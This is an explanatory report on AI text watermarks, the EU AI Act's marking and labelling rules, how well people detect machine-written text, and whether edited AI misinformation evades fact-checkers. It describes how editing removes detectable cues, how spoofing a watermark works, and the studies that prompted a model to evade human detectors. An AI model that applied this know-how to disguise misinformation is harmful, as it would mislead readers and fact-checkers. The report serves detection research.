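A text can still carry a watermark after a second model rewords it. Claude's watermark applies to the words Claude chooses, so an article that it rewrites or translates can carry the mark whoever wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could end up with an AI signature after Claude cleaned them up. A detectable mark is likely after translation but less likely after proofreading, where Claude may change too few words to leave one.

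By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, although some older models don't carry the mark reliably under all settings. Only selected organisations, including regulators, media and fact-checkers, can still use the detector. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and says it is working to extend its provenance measures to text.

Each company's key detects only that company's watermark, so a fact-checker may have to try several detectors. None of them can identify text from models that don't add a watermark, including many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a text, and disinformation campaigns can choose models that don't add one.

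### A true text with a few false words

A watermark that survives light editing can also remain on text that someone has made false. For example, a watermarked 200-word leaflet might correctly state that bay leaf tea never cures measles. If someone changes "never" to "always", the leaflet becomes false, but its expected *z* score falls only from 5.66 to 5.63, so it still carries the company's watermark. Researchers call this *spoofing* because it can make a company's model look responsible for something it didn't write.

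Xie and colleagues designed a watermark that can reveal edits to generated text. The simplest version divides the vocabulary into two sets and pushes the model to alternate between them. A detector moves along the text two tokens at a time and checks that neighbouring tokens come from different sets. Inserting or replacing a word often breaks the alternation, which shows that someone edited the text and roughly where.

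To test this on misinformation, they generated 139 watermarked texts of 100 tokens each with OPT-2.7b, a small open model. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each text into clear misinformation by changing at most six words. People checked 50 of the altered texts and agreed that 90% were clear misinformation.

| Tokens changed | Texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
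| 3–9 | 36 | 91.7% |

This is about 121 of the 139 texts. The detector missed almost one in five of the one-word changes, the kind of edit that made the leaflet false. A replacement that happens to come from the expected set leaves the alternation intact. Removing two words in a row does too, so the researchers also tried a longer pattern with four sets, which caught deletions better but made the text worse.

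The false-alarm rate limits the practical use of these figures. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of positions away from any edit had a false alarm within three tokens. At that rate, an unedited 100-token text would contain about one false alarm on average. The detector could help a fact-checker decide which words to examine first, but it raises too many false alarms to prove tampering. It would also flag an editor's corrections, because it detects changed words and cannot determine which version is true.

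The watermark also strongly biases the model's word choices. The misinformation test used a δ of 4.5, which multiplies the weight of favoured words by 90, whereas SynthID-Text avoids favouring words. A company that used this watermark to find edits would have to accept worse writing.

### Looking up stored outputs

A company could instead keep a record of everything its model generates and search it for matches. Krishna and colleagues, whose paraphrasing software defeated DetectGPT, proposed this as a defence. A search for exact matches would fail if a single word had changed, but a search by meaning can still find a reworded text. A stored copy would also solve the leaflet problem, since anyone comparing the two versions would see that "never" had been changed to "always".

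A lookup covers only one company's outputs, and that company has to store much of what its users generate. EU rules don't require this storage. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content required logging "where necessary", but the final version made it optional.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark generated text in a way that software can detect (Article 50(2)). Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health (Article 50(4)). Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face the lower of the two.

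Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add marks to systems already on the market, but did not delay the labelling duty. Text that a model generated before 2 August also needs a label if a deployer publishes it after that date, unless an exception applies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out the details of marking. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI were not on the Commission's list, though the legal duty doesn't depend on signing. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so fact-checkers shouldn't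 have to try each one in turn.

The code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, which is about 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Many social-media posts are shorter than that. The low scores for short texts in the table above suggest that watermarks would often be of little use in such posts anyway.

Article 50 only partly covers open-weight models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to complete open-source AI systems, such as a chatbot, but not to a model released as a component for others to build on. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the article.

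Providers don't have to mark text when their system only assists with *standard editing*, such as correcting grammar or making minor stylistic changes. The exception doesn't cover changes that affect meaning, style or intent, such as having a model insert "never" into the bay-leaf claim. Summaries and substantially rewritten text also need a mark.

The table shows how the duties apply to an article of more than 200 tokens on a matter of public interest.

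| Article | Provider must mark the output? | Publisher must label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output on a company's website | Yes | Yes |
| Model output that a person only spell-checked | Yes | Yes |
| Model output that a responsible editor fact-checked | Yes | No |
| Model output that a private person posts in a purely personal capacity | Yes | No |
| Human article that a model translated, with no human review | No | Apparently yes |

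The last row follows from two examples in the guidelines. One exempts AI translations from marking. The other exempts a translated article from labelling because a human reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label.

### The exception for reviewed text

A publisher can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, at minimum by checking the facts. A spell-check doesn't count, and neither does a review by a second AI system followed by a quick look from a person. The publisher must also make the responsible party's contact details easy to find. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

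There is a good case for exempting checked articles from AI labels. Their readers have someone to hold responsible, which may matter more to them than which words came from a machine. Without the exemption, a newspaper that carefully checked an AI-written summary would need the same label as a website that published thousands of unread articles. Readers could then learn little from a label about whether anyone had checked the facts, and publishers would have less reason to pay for checking.

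The exception makes a missing label hard to interpret, because the article could be human-written, machine-generated but properly reviewed, or in breach of the law. Publishers also have a commercial reason to claim the exception. Uuk relays a Cambridge researcher's point that engagement drops significantly when people know that AI generated something. According to Freshfields, publishers who follow the code must document their review process but don't have to record each review, so a regulator may struggle to establish whether anyone checked a particular article.

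A disinformation campaign that corrects the style of a machine-written article but keeps its false claim shouldn't qualify for a labeling exemption based on human review, because proper fact-checking would have caught the claim. The weakness is therefore mainly in enforcement. A dishonest publisher can name an editor and say the article was reviewed, and the editing that makes this plausible also weakens the watermark.

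If enough of the watermark survives editing, a fact-checker with access to the detector can find it in an unlabelled article. Finding it would be a reason to ask the publisher about its review, but it wouldn't prove a breach, because a properly reviewed article can also have a watermark and no label.

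## How well readers recognise machine text, raw and edited

Someone reading a false article usually has no detector or watermark key and must judge by the text alone. Ordinary readers do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Some people who regularly write with language models do much better, even when a machine has reworded the text. Researchers have barely tested either group on machine text that a person has edited.

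### Early results and misleading cues

In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's output from human writing. Short training sessions raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles were machine-written. The participants were right 50–52% of the time.

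Jakesch and colleagues also looked at why people failed. Readers took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although models produce all of these easily. Readers tended to agree with one another, so they shared the same wrong assumptions. Hancock warned in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that developers could exploit those assumptions to make machine text seem "more human than human". A propagandist could do the same by editing generated text to add contractions and mentions of family.

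### Ordinary readers and newer models

Later studies used better models and a wider range of texts, but readers still scored low. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed Czech speakers pairs of passages that continued the same original text, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five medical-simulation researchers to classify introductions to papers in their field by five degrees of AI use. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) covered ten genres in *TURING*. Lancaster University's *Text editions* is an online test with human-written and machine-written reviews.

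| Study | Readers | Texts | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | About half of 254 Czech speakers | Pairs of about 100 words each | 55% | 50% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 researchers | 150 introductions | 19% | 20% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | 500 texts | 59% | 50% |
| Lancaster University | 7,066 responses by July 2026 | 15 reviews per test | 65% | 50% |

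Professional experience with the subject did not help much. In a German study listed in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In *TURING*, two detection tools did better, reaching 88% on the same kinds of text.

The largest recent test of news is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Loth and colleagues ran it on JudgeGPT, a website where visitors use sliders to rate news fragments. A companion program, RogueGPT, generates the machine-written ones. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) describes versions in English, German, French and Spanish. Average origin scores for six models ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, where 0.5 is the midpoint, and small open models with 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves few human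 texts for comparison. The published totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants rating at least five fragments each, as the paper states, would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

Participants in all these tests were told to look for machine text, unlike everyday readers. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 Americans. People who got no hint about the source mostly did not suspect a machine, as the title of Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive* suggests. Detection rates on social media are therefore probably lower than in the laboratory.

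### Readers who write with language models

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found readers who did far better than this. They took 150 English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, and had models write 150 counterparts from the same titles and subtitles. Annotators read the articles in five batches of 60, half of them machine-written. They gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation for each article, and nobody told them which answers were wrong.

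Nine people judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. Four of them seldom used language models or did not use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing, yet their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, used models for writing or editing daily or weekly. They flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones.

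Only the experts judged the remaining batches. Their majority vote was correct for 299 of the 300 articles, and the one error was a machine-generated article labelled as human. No human-written article was mislabelled, but with only 150 of them in the sample, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

The recruitment process does not support what the paper's title suggests, that frequent use of ChatGPT is enough to make someone a good detector. After one annotator did very well in a pilot, the researchers recruited ten more people who had experience of editing model output. Five failed a trial with five difficult articles, and a sixth fell short of the required 90% on the full first batch. Experience with models may be necessary for this skill, but it is not sufficient. The four later batches are a fairer test than the first, because the researchers used the first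 to choose the experts.

### Paraphrased and "humanised" articles

In two batches, the researchers tested ways to hide the machine's style. For the *paraphrased* articles, GPT-4o reworded its own text sentence by sentence. They also gave it real people's names from the human articles, because the experts had learned to spot invented ones.

To produce the *humanised* articles, the researchers paid the experts to list their clues and compiled the answers into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook and sample articles to o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and told it to write something that a reader with the guidebook would not recognise as machine-written. They had first tried having a model revise finished articles one trait at a time, but the repeated revisions added new machine traits. The humanised articles were therefore raw output from an elaborate prompt.

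The table gives the share of machine articles that the experts and one commercial detector caught.

| Machine articles | Majority vote | Average expert | Weakest expert | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 77% |
| o1-Pro, humanised | 100% | 74% | 0% | 47% |

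Paraphrasing had no visible effect on how well the experts detected machine text. Their majority vote still identified humanised articles, but one expert missed all 30, and the experts gave their lowest confidence rating in 15% of judgments in that batch. A false article is more likely to get past a single skilled reader than the majority vote suggests.

Voting is also slow. The annotators got through 8 to 12 articles an hour, so a verdict from five of them takes about half an hour of work. An investigator could do that for a few articles from a suspicious website, but a platform could not do it for every post. A version of Pangram trained on humanised text caught as many machine articles as the vote did, though it also flagged 2.7% of the human-written ones.

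### The cues, and which of them an editor removes

GPT-4o sorted the experts' explanations into categories the researchers had defined. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%), quotations (22%) and clarity (20%). The experts knew words that models overuse, such as "testament", "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed lists of exactly three items, a lack of humour or surprise, overlong explanations in the text, and quoted sources who all spoke in the same formal voice as the article.

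Formality was the least reliable cue. The expert who did badly on o1-Pro had treated contractions and slang as signs of a person, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Readers with little experience of models made similar mistakes. They attributed any fancy word or neutral tone to a machine, and they expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the opposite was true.

Light editing can remove some of these cues in minutes. Suppose a model writes this about the bay-leaf cure: "Bay leaf tea stands as a vibrant testament to nature's healing power," notes Dr. Emily Carter, a leading expert. An editor might change it to: "Bay leaf tea works, and it's cheap," says Dr. Emily Carter, a leading expert. This removes the stock phrase and the word "notes", which the experts recognised as a machine's substitute for "says". The editor can also take out bullet points with bold headings and any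 leftover offer by the chatbot to shorten the article.

The passage about Dr. Carter still gives no hospital, patients or date for her discovery. Her name is also a clue, since 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found the same lack of detail in machine text across nine languages. Where machine texts stayed general, human texts contained numbers, names, places and dates. Human texts also had more cultural nuance and varied more in length, structure and mood. Explaining these differences in the prompt closed the gap at least partly in over half of the cases, but cultural nuance and variety remained difficult.

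A dishonest editor can fill in missing detail in a few seconds by inventing, say, a clinic in Leeds and 40 cured children, whereas an honest editor has to do some reporting. The invented details make the article look more human, but they also give a fact-checker something specific to look up.

Structure takes more work to change than wording. An editor who only replaces phrases leaves the order of the points, the evenly sized paragraphs and the uplifting conclusion as they were. Similarities across texts also survive editing, because nobody can see them in a single article. A person who corrects 400 posts one at a time may leave them all with the same outline, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell.

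Machine rewording appears to be worse than a human edit at removing even the easy cues. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased GPT-4o articles, up from 70% for unparaphrased ones. This fits the results for detection software, where polishing by a second model did little to make text look human. The humanising prompt, which listed words to avoid, however, lowered the share mentioning vocabulary for o1-Pro from 57% to 42%.

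### Has anyone tested human-edited machine text on readers?

No published experiment appears to have asked people to tell human-edited machine articles from human-written ones. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reviews several studies of edited and jointly written text, but those studies measure how well software detects such text. The closest tests of human readers each differ from such an experiment in an important way.

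The best evidence on curation comes from poetry. In 2021, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink had GPT-2 write poems and showed readers either a random one or one that people had picked as the best. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reports that readers struggled to identify the picked poems as machine-written. But *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) calls the difference between the two conditions small. It also describes a haiku experiment in which readers could not tell machine poems from human ones, with or without human intervention. If people already fail on raw poems, editing can't make them do much worse. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), readers judged 54% of human poems and 52% of unselected machine poems to be human-written.

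*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether a warning about detection software would lead people to disguise their use of AI. Twenty-one participants wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and about half of them saw the warning. Then 251 judges compared pairs of the essays and chose the warned writer's essay as the human one 54% of the time. However, both groups had mostly pasted the chatbot's text, with average overlap scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, so there was hardly any editing to detect. The significance test also treated 1,999 judgments of only 41 essays as independent, and a few unusual essays could account for the difference.

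Two other studies collected edited texts but did not ask readers to identify machine writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had authors edit machine-written and human abstracts, then had reviewers vote on whether to accept them. The source of the abstract made no difference to the votes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked writers to edit a model's paragraph until it reflected their own political opinion. Readers then rated the results with no mention of AI. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were minor. People who approve a machine's draft may therefore publish something very close to raw output, even when they are free to edit it.

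Human editing probably lowers experts' accuracy more than ordinary readers'. Ordinary readers already perform close to chance, so their accuracy can't fall much. The experts relied most on vocabulary, which is the first thing an editor changes.

### Practice, newer models and short posts

People can learn to recognise machine text if someone tells them when they are wrong. In the Czech experiment, readers who saw the right answer after each pair averaged 65% correct, ten percentage points more than those who did not, and they improved as the test went on. Feedback also brought readers' confidence closer to their accuracy. Without it, the readers who felt most certain were wrong more than half the time. Readers also tended to assume that the easier text to read was the human one, and feedback weakened that habit.

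Practice alone helps less consistently. University of Pennsylvania's *Real or fake text* describes a game in which players look for the point where a human text turns into a machine's, and some players improved with time and motivation. Kalashnikova and colleagues found almost no learning during their test. On JudgeGPT, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when tired participants increasingly answered "fake". Social media offers poor conditions for learning, since people read far more than 30 posts and almost never find out who wrote them.

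How well readers recognise machine text also depends on which model wrote it. One of Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. When the articles came from Claude, that expert's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the share of human articles the expert wrongly labelled as machine-generated rose from zero to 30%. The other four experts coped well with the change, so readers who use more cues may adapt to new models too. But all the models in the study date from 2024, and no comparable test covers the current ones.

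When the experts wrongly labelled human writing as machine-generated, 31% of their explanations cited vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". If people pick up these words from chatbots, or let a model polish their drafts, readers who rely on vocabulary will wrongly accuse more and more of them. Amazon customers already accuse books of being machine-written, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that such accusations could reflect real recognition, mistakes or both.

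Results for short texts vary widely. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 19 language-technology researchers and students with experience of machine text averaged 88% accuracy across 16 datasets, but the one annotator who judged Arabic dialect tweets scored 50%. Tweets have no conclusion and often no quotations, so they lack several of the cues the experts favoured. That annotator also saw one tweet at a time, which is harder than comparing a pair. However, in an earlier study that Wang and colleagues list, accuracy was 78% for social-media comments by GPT-3.5 and only 57% for news. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social-media posts, so their near-perfect result for articles should not be applied to them.

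### Recognising style and recognising falsehood

The experts' skill is in judging whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it did not appear to be an important cue for their annotators.

A reader who treats machine style as a warning sign will distrust the hospital's accurate, machine-written leaflet and may be less wary of a false post that contains slang and a spelling mistake. General suspicion is no substitute for judgment either. Loth and colleagues identified two groups among their participants: "Believers", who trusted most of what they read, and "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings regardless of who wrote it. A Skeptic would reject both the bay-leaf post and the hospital's leaflet.

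## Whether edited falsehoods pass fact-checking more easily

Editing a false article might help it avoid a fact-checker's verdict, even though the evidence against its claim stays the same. Before giving a verdict, a fact-checker has to notice the article, work out what it claims, look for earlier checks and find evidence. If the fact-checker fails at any of these steps, the falsehood never gets a verdict.

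### What an editor can change at each step

Fact-checkers pass over most false text when they choose what to check. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that its software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social-media posts during the 2024 election campaign. The charity gave about 217 verdicts on new or repeated claims, roughly one for every 660 items.

Unedited output sometimes contains oddities that attract attention. In *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a few of the Covid-19 misinformation texts written by GPT-3 disputed the claim they were meant to spread, remarking that no scientific evidence supported it. An editor can delete such a remark in seconds, along with contradictions and leftover chatbot messages. Readers then have less reason to mock or report the post. But fact-checkers look for claims that matter to the public, and a polished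 post that spreads further is a stronger candidate for a check. Posting from a small account offers little protection from fact-checkers either. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that AI-generated misinformation tended to come from smaller accounts than other misinformation, yet was significantly more likely to go viral.

Fact-checkers next work out exactly what the text claims. "Bay leaf tea cures measles in two days" is easy to check. An editor could change it to "Many parents swear by bay leaf tea when measles strikes", which implies a cure but states only that many parents believe in the tea. A fact-checker can still address the implication, though the publisher can deny having meant it. The edit also makes the message much weaker, since readers are no longer told that the tea cures measles in two days. Fact-checkers also have plenty of practice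 with such material. Full Fact finds that misleading use of genuine information, such as a statistic without its timeframe, is more common than outright fabrication.

Earlier fact-checks save work because false claims return. Full Fact lists claims about hospital waiting lists, unemployment and deportations among those that keep coming back whatever it does. Software can help by comparing each new sentence with a database of claims that somebody has already checked. A very simple method measures the overlap in vocabulary:

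overlap = words that appear in both sentences ÷ distinct words in the two sentences together

Suppose the database contains "Bay leaf tea cures measles in two days", with the verdict "false".

| New sentence | Overlap | True or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking bay leaf tea cures measles within two days | 7/10 = 0.70 | False |
| Measles clears within 48 hours if you drink an infusion of bay | 2/18 = 0.11 | False |
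| Bay leaf tea never cures measles in two days | 8/9 = 0.89 | True |

The software would still easily match the lightly edited version but miss the rewritten one. Its best match is the true sentence. Software that compares meaning should handle the rewriting better, but it also has to work out whether a sentence makes the claim or denies it. Bulk publishers can get the same advantage without an editor, since a model that writes 400 posts about bay leaf tea will word many of them differently.

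How much editing hinders fact-checking depends on the claim. Raw output often includes invented experts and studies, and a fact-checker who finds no trace of a quoted "Dr. Emily Carter" has a quick reason to doubt the article. If an editor deletes her, the fact-checker loses that clue but can still check a claim about measles against the medical evidence. A false report of a single event is easier to protect by making it vague. If an article says that a named clinic in Leeds closed after 40 children fell ill, a fact-checker could settle the matter by phoning the clinic. If the editor changes this to "a clinic in the north of England", the fact-checker may find nothing that proves or disproves it.

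Some publishers attach a falsehood to a real person or institution. In 2025 Full Fact checked a fabricated article that imitated the *Guardian* and carried the byline of Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary. Such checks can be slow because they may depend on original documents or official confirmation. But the false byline is also a second falsehood that the fact-checker can disprove.

Editing does little to change a fact-check's verdict if the false claim stays in. Correcting minor errors may remove a few lines from the fact-check, but the main claim, for example that bay leaf tea cures measles, is still false.

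### "Fake news" classifiers that never look anything up

Much of the research on automatic fake news detection skips all these steps. Developers instead train a classifier on articles labelled true or false, hoping that liars write differently from honest people. Schuster and colleagues found that this works poorly on machine-written falsehoods.

Their classifier distinguished true from false machine-written sentences with 71% accuracy, and even that probably overstates how well it detects falsehoods. The researchers labelled an answer false if any part of it was false, so the false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length got 56% right. On answers of up to ten words, the main classifier's accuracy fell to 62%.

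Schuster and colleagues also gave about 100 of the examples to two volunteers. The one who could consult outside sources had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for the one who judged from the text alone. The gap suggests how much outside evidence can help, although part of it may reflect differences between the two people. In the test with added and deleted negatives, participants without outside evidence recognised only 59% of the altered articles, even though the negatives were highlighted.

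Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* that a style classifier may learn to recognize machine-written text instead of falsehood. They trained ten classifiers on true articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT. On entertainment news, the classifiers caught 98–100% of the machine-written fakes but only 56–78% of the human-written ones.

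All the machine text in the training data was false, so a classifier could do well by treating machine style as a sign of falsehood. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The classifiers labeled only 24–58% of these paraphrases true. RoBERTa-Large, the best at catching human-written fakes, did worst, labeling about three in four paraphrases false. After the researchers added paraphrased true articles to its training data, it labeled 91% true, and its detection of human-written fakes rose from 78% to 84%.

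The near-perfect results for machine-written fakes therefore came largely from detecting machine writing rather than falsehood. If a person edited such a fake until it looked human, the original classifiers would probably catch it less often, perhaps at a rate closer to their 56–78% for human-written fakes. Su and colleagues didn't test hand-edited articles, so this is a prediction. Honest publishers would have the same incentive to edit, since these classifiers would label many true articles as fake if a model had reworded them.

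### What "harder to detect" meant in two early studies

Two studies from 2023 reached the opposite conclusion, that machine-written misinformation is harder to detect than human-written misinformation. Both compared human text only with unedited machine text.

Zhou and colleagues started with 250 typical Covid-19 falsehoods written by people. They reduced each one to its basic story, purpose and evidence, then had GPT-3 write a news item and an informal post from that summary. A classifier trained on social-media posts from the pandemic caught 498 of 500 human-written texts and 473 of 500 machine-written ones. The machine-written texts were harder to detect in that the classifier missed 5.4% of them, compared with 0.4% of the human-written ones. The test contained no true texts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

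Of the 27 machine texts that the classifier missed, 21 mentioned an authority, such as a government or the World Health Organization, and 13 contained some accurate information. Some may barely have been misinformation. One sample output was written from a summary that called masks ineffective, but it ended by recommending masks and hand-washing. If other outputs changed in the same way, part of the drop in detection came from texts that no longer made the false claim.

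This classifier was trained on human posts, while the classifiers in Su and colleagues' study were also trained on machine-written fakes. This could explain why machine text was harder to catch in one study and easier in the other. The effect of editing on a style classifier therefore depends on its training. Making a machine-written fake look more human might help it evade one classifier but make another more likely to flag it.

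Zhou and colleagues then compared 120 pairs of human and machine texts using advice that two veteran journalists, Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, had written for the public. Their advice is to ask who the sources are, what the evidence is and what other explanations are possible. Machine-written news did well by these standards. It included details to make its sources look credible in 38% of texts, compared with 12% for the human versions, and acknowledged uncertainty or alternatives in 23%, compared with 2%.

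A reader who only checks that an article names a source will therefore tend to trust machine-written falsehoods more. Opening the source is a much better test. One of the outputs cited an impressive-sounding study in *Nature* of more than 25,000 people in 25 countries, which anyone can look for by searching the journal.

The other early study, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), tested rewording. ChatGPT produced three new versions of false news items written by people: a paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing in a "serious, calm and informative" style, and a full news story expanded from the item's opening sentences. Ten crowd workers labelled political news items as factual or not from their own impressions. GPT-4 did the same for items on three subjects, with instructions to reason step by step but without search. The table gives the share of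 false items that each labelled correctly.

| Version | Crowd workers, politics | GPT-4, politics | GPT-4, Covid-19 | GPT-4, entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 41% | 63% | 81% | 26% |
| Paraphrased | 38% | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| Rewritten to convince | 24% | 54% | 73% | 25% |
| Expanded into a story | 21% | 42% | 53% | 26% |

Crowd workers detected paraphrased falsehoods about as often as the originals. Detection dropped clearly when ChatGPT was told to be persuasive or was allowed to add material. Expanded stories also contain new claims, so they aren't just rewordings of the originals. GPT-4's detection followed a similar pattern on politics and Covid-19 but hardly changed on entertainment, where it missed most of the falsehoods in every version.

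"Harder to detect" here meant that fewer false items were labeled "nonfactual". The test included no true items, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The calm, informative style may have made people more trusting in general rather than worse at telling true from false. A fact-checker with evidence would have had much the same reasons to reject the original, the paraphrase and the rewritten version.

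### A competition to write fake news

*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at Penn State University in spring 2024 that included some hand-edited machine text. Competing for prizes of up to $500, 110 students and staff used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot to create 252 fake news stories. They had to explain how they made each story and why it was false. Then 84 other people each judged nine of the fakes and nine real articles without using the internet.

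People and GPT-4o both caught about 60% of the fakes. GPT-4o was 68% better on average at recognising real news, which the researchers attribute to its training on up-to-date online material. The task was unusually hard for people because the organisers had picked strange but true stories as the real articles. The participants also knew to expect fakes and tended to answer "fake" too often.

Knowledge of the subject mattered a good deal. People caught 67% of the fake stories about local events, while GPT-4o caught only 29%. The participants lived or worked near the places in these stories, and the model's training data probably contained little about them.

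The creators' explanations allow a rough comparison of methods. The table covers stories without images. The story counts are calculated from the published percentages. The figures for people appear to be majority votes, since three participants judged each story.

| What the creator did | Stories | Caught by people | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model a direct instruction | 59 | 68% | 63% | 75% |
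| Asked the model for repeated improvements | 37 | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Chose the most convincing of several outputs | 9 | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Revised the text by hand | 13 | 38% | 77% | 85% |

Hand-revised stories fooled people more often than any other kind in the table, but the two models caught most of them. The creators had looked for unnatural phrases and details that people also notice, such as fake-sounding names and unrealistic locations. The models' better results on these stories would fit the idea that human editing makes a fake easier for some automatic judges to catch.

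The samples are too small to rely on. People caught five of the 13 hand-revised stories, so their true detection rate for such stories could plausibly be from about 18% to 64%. Many creators also combined several methods, and those who revised by hand may have started with better stories. Choosing the best of several outputs made no visible difference to how often people caught the stories, but only nine stories used that method.

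The participants couldn't look anything up, so the competition measured how plausible the stories seemed. A single web search might have exposed a hand-revised story that fooled two of its three judges. The creators had to explain why their stories were false, and a fact-checker could often have found the same reasons.

### Models that look for evidence

A model with access to a search engine can do much more of a fact-checker's job than the classifiers above. It can split a text into claims, search for each one and compare it with the results. Light editing should affect this model less than a style classifier, because the claims stay the same. Vague wording could still be a problem, since a search for "a clinic in the north of England" returns less useful results than a search for the clinic's name. For a very new falsehood, the search may return mostly pages that repeat it.

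GPT-4 and GPT-4o were leading models when researchers ran the tests above, but current models are far more capable, so the detection rates from those tests are a poor guide to how a current model with search would perform.

Many people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. Full Fact notes that X users now commonly reply to a doubtful post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true, and that AI tools can get the answer very wrong. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about false claims and fake content circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them. A falsehood may therefore pass because the chatbot fails to find or use an existing fact-check, rather than because the falsehood was better edited.

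### What working fact-checkers see

For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to examine 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Using a model of how false information leads to harm, they found that 46 had real potential to contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential.

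The study's sample consists of different types of videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common each type is. The listed types don't include articles and posts that someone wrote with a model and then published, so the study is a poor guide to edited text. Fact-checkers may rarely see such text, or they may see it without knowing, because someone checking a written claim about measles has little reason to ask whether a model helped write it.

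The same problem affects counts of AI-related fact-checks. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. A fake video is often recognisable as AI-generated, but a well-edited article may not be, so editing could keep a text out of these statistics even if a fact-checker found it false.

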